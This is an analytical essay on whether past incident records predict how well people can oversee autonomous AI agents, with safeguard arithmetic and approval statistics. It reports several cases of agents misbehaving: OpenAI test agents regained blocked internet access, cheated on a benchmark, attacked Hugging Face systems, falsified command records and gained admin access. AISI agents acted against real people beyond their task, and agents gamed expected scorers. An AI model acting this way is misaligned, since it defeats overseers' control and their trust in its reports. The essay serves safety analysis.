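The account comes from the tool's vendor, which chose the investigations described, so they do not show how often the agent is wrong. The 13 minutes cover only the diagnosis and are not comparable with the response delays in the table. But the agent's design limits the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its actions only read information. For ambiguous questions, it consults models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

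The system's memory is a weaker point. It stores engineers' corrections and supplies them to every later investigation. Somarouthu admits that the process for saving corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. A bad correction could therefore mislead many investigations, whereas a tired engineer's mistake usually affects one.

In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still confuses correlation with causation when looking for a root cause. Cloudflare's outage would have been a hard test for AI because the company's status page failed at the same time by coincidence. Palcuie also discusses how engineers can use AI on call without losing the expertise they will need for failures it cannot solve.

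An agent may also repair the symptom. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast episode, sets out five levels of automation:

1. The system alerts a person.
2. It restarts or rolls back when it recognises a known pattern.
3. It investigates and reports a probable cause.
4. It proposes a code fix for a person to approve.
5. It fixes the fault and releases the fix alone.

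The host Darin Pope doubts that the last level is possible in the next few years. Pope gives the example of a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent may add a check for the value without finding out why it is missing. At the hypothetical bank, such a repair could turn a crash into a silent failure, with the model scoring payments using zeros in place of the missing values.

Pope's guest, Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, would hand the pager to an agent today but would not have six months earlier. In Dhandala's arrangement, the agent writes the fix and a person reviews it before release. That review may be cursory, since Dhandala's 22 engineers release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it.

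An operator that wants a faster stop could let an agent pause a faulty job but leave changes to the code to people. A mistaken pause would delay the job, but the agent could not spread the fault through a wrong repair.

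## What the records imply for overseeing more autonomous AI

Most of the systems in these records did one narrow job. Companies now give agents longer tasks and wider access, and anyone who uses the old records to predict how well people will oversee those agents is assuming that:

- the causes of past delays will still be there;
- harm will build up slowly enough for people to step in;
- a failing system will not work around attempts to stop it;
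- failures will mostly happen one at a time;
- the people in charge will still have the skills to take over.

### Causes that carry over

More autonomous AI can also fail silently, as with the laboratory agent that used a single fruit fly and would still have passed its test. Real failures will probably become harder to find, because harmful actions are so rare among harmless ones that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

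Unclear ownership comes from how companies divide work, so new software does not remove it. Singh points out that monitoring more agents produces more records without necessarily showing how the agents' actions are connected. A reviewer may understand one task completely but miss that a discovery made during it changed what agents did in another.

### Less time to step in

Fast failures predate AI agents. Knight Capital's router probably passed its limit within a second. But unlike trading firms, most companies that use agents are not required to have limits and kill functions.

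Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code's turns last, where a turn is the work between a user's message and Claude's next stop. In late 2025 and early 2026, half of turns ended within about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

In traffic from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. People therefore seem to be least involved in the tasks that are hardest to check.

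Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million tool calls. The researchers could examine only single calls, so the figure may miss damage that builds up over several steps that each look harmless. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real effect.

### Agents that work around obstacles

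A fault caused by a renamed column ends when an engineer restores the name, but OpenAI's test agents regained internet access by a new route within about a day of the July restart. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An operator can't assume that closing one route has stopped agents like these, so it has to end the run or show that they have stopped trying.

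Agents may also act on how they expect to be judged. Most of OpenAI's agents had already cheated to find the answer that ExploitGym asked for. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, and many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. An agent that reasons about its scorer like this could behave well in a test and differently in use.

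GPT-4o's flattery was a milder form of this problem. Unlike earlier systems, agents can alter the evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified records of their commands. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

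### One error in many copies

If 100 clerks each independently make a serious mistake on 1% of days, their employer can expect about one mistake a day. If 100 copies of an agent all make the same mistake on the same 1% of days, the average is still one a day, but the mistakes come 100 at a time. Mistakes that happen together are easier to notice than scattered ones, but much harder to repair.

Shared errors predate AI agents, and one at AXA Rosenberg harmed 608 portfolios. Agents add a further danger, because an AI monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their error and fail to detect it.

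### Supervising work that people no longer do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, and operators have to do it when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. They also need a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it, but someone who has to act on an alarm at once has no time for that.

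Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A person also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and takes more into account than the person can. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. In August 2025, Claude's ability to recover from its own mistakes hid faults in a similar way by helping to keep Anthropic's evaluation scores up.

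Coding agents now provide some evidence on how much attention users pay when approving an AI's actions. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence that users are inattentive.

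A test reported by the technology website Hyrax is more informative. People blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse as the session went on. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product that contains the classifier, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

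Experienced users keep supervising Claude even as they give it more autonomy. In Anthropic's usage data, they let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but interrupted it in 9% of turns, compared with 5%. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

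*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to the engineers who respond to outages. They safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. Suppose a team of five handles 100 incidents a year and an AI agent takes over 95 of them. Each engineer then handles one incident a year instead of 20, and it is one the agent could not solve.

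Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so simulator training has to teach general strategies. An operator of AI agents could likewise reserve some routine incidents for people and accept slower repairs on those. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

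### New failures from automation meant to prevent them

Hochstein's objection to putting AI agents on call rests on an earlier post. *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Hochstein, 2017) proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix something minor or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. The post gives three examples from Amazon's cloud services. In 2017 an outage followed an attempt to debug a slow billing system. In 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service, and in 2012 the fault was in a program that monitored the health of other servers.

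In August 2026 Hochstein extended this to agents. A control system has to be complex to handle many kinds of failure, but people find complex behaviour harder to predict. Hochstein expects agents on call to fix many incidents until one is too hard for them, and fears that an agent will then try a repair, make things worse and try again instead of paging a person. The engineers who eventually step in would have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still changing things.

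Knight Capital's attempted repair spread the fault from one server to eight, which shows that a fix can make a failure worse even when people carry it out. The three Amazon outages are weaker evidence because Hochstein chose them to illustrate a pattern.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that the automation did more harm than good. Suppose a system would have 100 major incidents a year without an automatic repair tool, and the tool prevents 95 and causes five new ones. Half of the ten incidents that year would involve the tool, but the total would have fallen by 90%. Hochstein worries more about the severity of the new incidents than their number. If each of the five did 20 times as much damage as an ordinary incident, the year's damage would equal that of 105 ordinary incidents, slightly more than without the tool.

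The records may also understate automation's part in failures. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes a sequence that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker identified in critical workplaces. People work around the difficulties that a new technology brings, which hides those difficulties from everyone else. When a situation arises that the workarounds cannot handle, others look back at what seemed to be a smoothly running system and blame "human error". Amazon blamed user error after its agent Kiro deleted an environment, which could be an example, but the facts are disputed.

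### The case that the records are a warning

The scaling error in AXA Rosenberg's model and the fault in Facebook's ranking code each lasted for months after somebody noticed a problem, although both companies had skilled staff and a strong interest in finding the cause. Neither system concealed its fault or worked around repairs. OpenAI's staff received a correct alert in June and decided that the evaluation could continue. If people were this slow with systems that mostly didn't resist correction, they will probably be too slow with agents that finish sooner and work around repairs.

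This argument holds only if nothing else improves. Agents have fuller logs and faster monitors than AXA Rosenberg had. Some of the past delays were also long because little was at stake, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

Unannounced drills could provide evidence that oversight can be fast enough, especially if testers designed some of the harmful actions to evade the monitors. If operators' staff and software repeatedly stopped such actions early enough to prevent most of the damage, we should no longer expect oversight to be slow by default. One company's success would not be enough, because the operators most willing to publish such drills are probably the best prepared.

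### The case that the records are encouraging

Most of these failures could have been prevented without a scientific advance. Most of the remedies were already known and took little work, such as counting the entries in Cloudflare's file or connecting Knight's limit to a working block on orders.

Agents that write out their reasoning also leave better evidence than a pricing model does. AI monitors can read these records as fast as agents produce them, and in Anthropic's test the classifier's performance did not decline over time. OpenAI's retrospective test of its own monitors supports the same conclusion.

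A simple remedy is much easier to name after a failure than before it. Cloudflare's software had thousands of properties that someone could have counted, and it would have been hard to know in advance which one mattered. A classifier that blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands still let 116 through. The encouraging evidence also depends heavily on agents continuing to write down what they are doing.

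There would be less reason for optimism about overseeing more autonomous AI if monitors with settings fixed in advance missed serious failures that people later found by checking random samples. The same would be true if companies kept having the same kinds of failure after adopting the known remedies, because something other than a missing check would then be the obstacle.

### The case that the records are a poor guide

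Averaging the delays in the cases compared earlier would not give a reliable estimate of how long a company will take to stop its customer-service agent. Only eight of the cases have figures for both delays, and they are not a random sample. The systems also differ, since Knight's router followed fixed rules whereas an agent chooses its own steps. The best-documented agent incident happened in a test with the usual safeguards switched off.

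A biased sample of incidents can prove that something is possible, though it is a poor basis for estimating rates or typical delays. One case is enough to show that trained staff can receive a correct alert, trace its source and let the activity continue. Their reasons for letting it continue have little to do with whether the software contained a learned model.

Sceptics would have better evidence if several operators published complete logs with common definitions, including failures their monitors caught within minutes. If those logs showed that agent incidents had the same causes and similar delays as older ones, sceptics would have reason to think the old records are a better guide than they now seem. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, would also help because they are less likely to depend on who was hurt or whether the press took an interest.

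Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people when information is scattered. US pesticide reporting, for example, involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies. A system that accepted reports only from OpenAI or only from Hugging Face would have recorded only part of the case.

All three views give a reason to limit in advance what agents can do. A pessimist expects people to respond late, an optimist can point out that such limits are ordinary and well understood, and a sceptic can adopt them without predicting any delay.

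### Ten minutes of damage, eight hours to notice

Suppose an agent is tidying a customer's database. It wrongly deletes 10,000 records in ten minutes, and staff notice eight hours later. If the damage builds up steadily over a time *T*, a stop can prevent this share of it:

1 − (detection delay + response delay) ÷ *T*

Once the two delays add up to more than *T*, stopping the system prevents no damage. Cutting the detection delay from eight hours to one would be a large improvement by the standards of these incidents, but it would not save any records.

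| Safeguard | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Staff notice after one hour instead of eight | The agent still deletes all 10,000 records |
| Software stops the agent after one minute | The agent deletes 1,000 |
| The agent has permission to read but not delete | The agent deletes none |
| The database accepts at most 20 deletions an hour from the agent | The agent deletes 160 before staff notice |
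| A program copies the database first, to a place the agent cannot reach | Staff can restore all 10,000 |
| A person or program must approve any bulk deletion | The result depends on how good the check is |

The hourly limit slows the damage to a speed people can deal with. Noticing the damage an hour sooner saves 20 records, so faster detection is worthwhile again.

Faster detection also limits how many systems an error damages and makes recovery easier. Suppose an agent works on a new database every ten minutes and makes the same error each time. If nobody notices for eight hours, it will damage 48 databases, and 50 copies of the agent working in parallel will damage 2,400. Halving the detection delay would spare half of them. If other people make 500 changes an hour to a database, restoring an eight-hour-old backup erases 4,000 of their changes unless staff can put them back.

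For a single ten-minute job, though, the delay no longer matters, and the expected loss is

*p* × *V* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *u*),

where *p* is the probability that the agent attempts the deletion, *V* is the value of what it can reach, *c* is the share of attempts that a check blocks, and *u* is the share of the damage that staff can undo. If the records are worth €20 each and the agent makes this mistake in one job in 1,000, the expected loss without safeguards is €200 per job. Permission to reach only a tenth of the records cuts it to €20. A check that blocks 89% of attempts brings it down to €2.20, and a backup that recovers 90% of the loss leaves 22 cents.

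Multiplying like this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent with an administrator's password could widen its own permissions, switch off the check and delete the backup. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to internal systems, so the backup and the check must be protected by credentials that no agent can obtain.

*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, includes a program that saves the state of a file, setting or database before an agent changes or deletes it. The program can't recall an email or undo a change in another company's system, so the design relies more on checks before these actions and recommends that a person approve any that are irreversible. Bainbridge had been stricter about failures that take only seconds, concluding that they need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response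 is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

An operator also has to know which actions it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, used a five-level scale to rate the reversibility of 536 tools that agents use. Their draft ratings differed from the labels supplied with the tools in 118 of the 481 cases where they could compare the two. A second set of ratings, from a reviewer who used AI, matched theirs in only 75 of 148 cases. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on what someone had saved beforehand and what had changed since, which helps explain why reversibility is hard to rate.

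### What the limits cost

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) observes that the autonomy that makes agents useful also brings new risks. Every limit on that autonomy therefore removes some of the usefulness customers pay for. If the database accepts only 20 deletions an hour, an agent would need 500 hours to carry out a legitimate request to remove 10,000 old records, unless someone lifted the limit.

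If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take more than eight hours. Reviewing only the 0.8% that seem irreversible takes four minutes. A shorter list would also avoid the long runs of requests after which people in Anthropic's test blocked only 5% of dangerous commands. But those people blocked just 17% at their best, so even a short list of approvals needs an automatic check as well.

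Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, and Hyrax infers that users read the plans more carefully. Users may have rejected some plans because they were unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the difference doesn't measure safety.

Anthropic says that business customers who let the classifier replace manual approval submit about 25% more code changes. That would imply that manual approval reduces output by a fifth, though the real effect may be smaller because teams that chose the automatic mode may already have been more productive. Anthropic also argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the test results support it.

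More selective checks can require far fewer approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs through a program that asks for approval according to how reversible an action is. It intervened in all 29 runs where they could link an attack to a particular action, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing intervened in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine requests for approval, or about one per 134 runs. With only 29 attacks, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%, and a live agent might respond to a refusal by trying something else.

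Isolating an agent from other systems avoids most permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach safe but "high-maintenance", because engineers have to configure each new ability separately.

During a cyber test, AISI's agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what the task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then stopped its highest-risk cyber tests until it had added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. It was ready to resume most of its testing around the start of October. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so tighter controls may make the tests less realistic. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the July incident and reported significant costs and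 delays to its research.

The only drawback of some limits is delay. For example, a company could hold an agent's outgoing emails for an hour so that staff could cancel them. That delay would be acceptable for monthly invoices but not for replies to customers waiting for an answer. If staff took eight hours to notice a mistake, the hold would help only if a person or program checked the emails during that hour.
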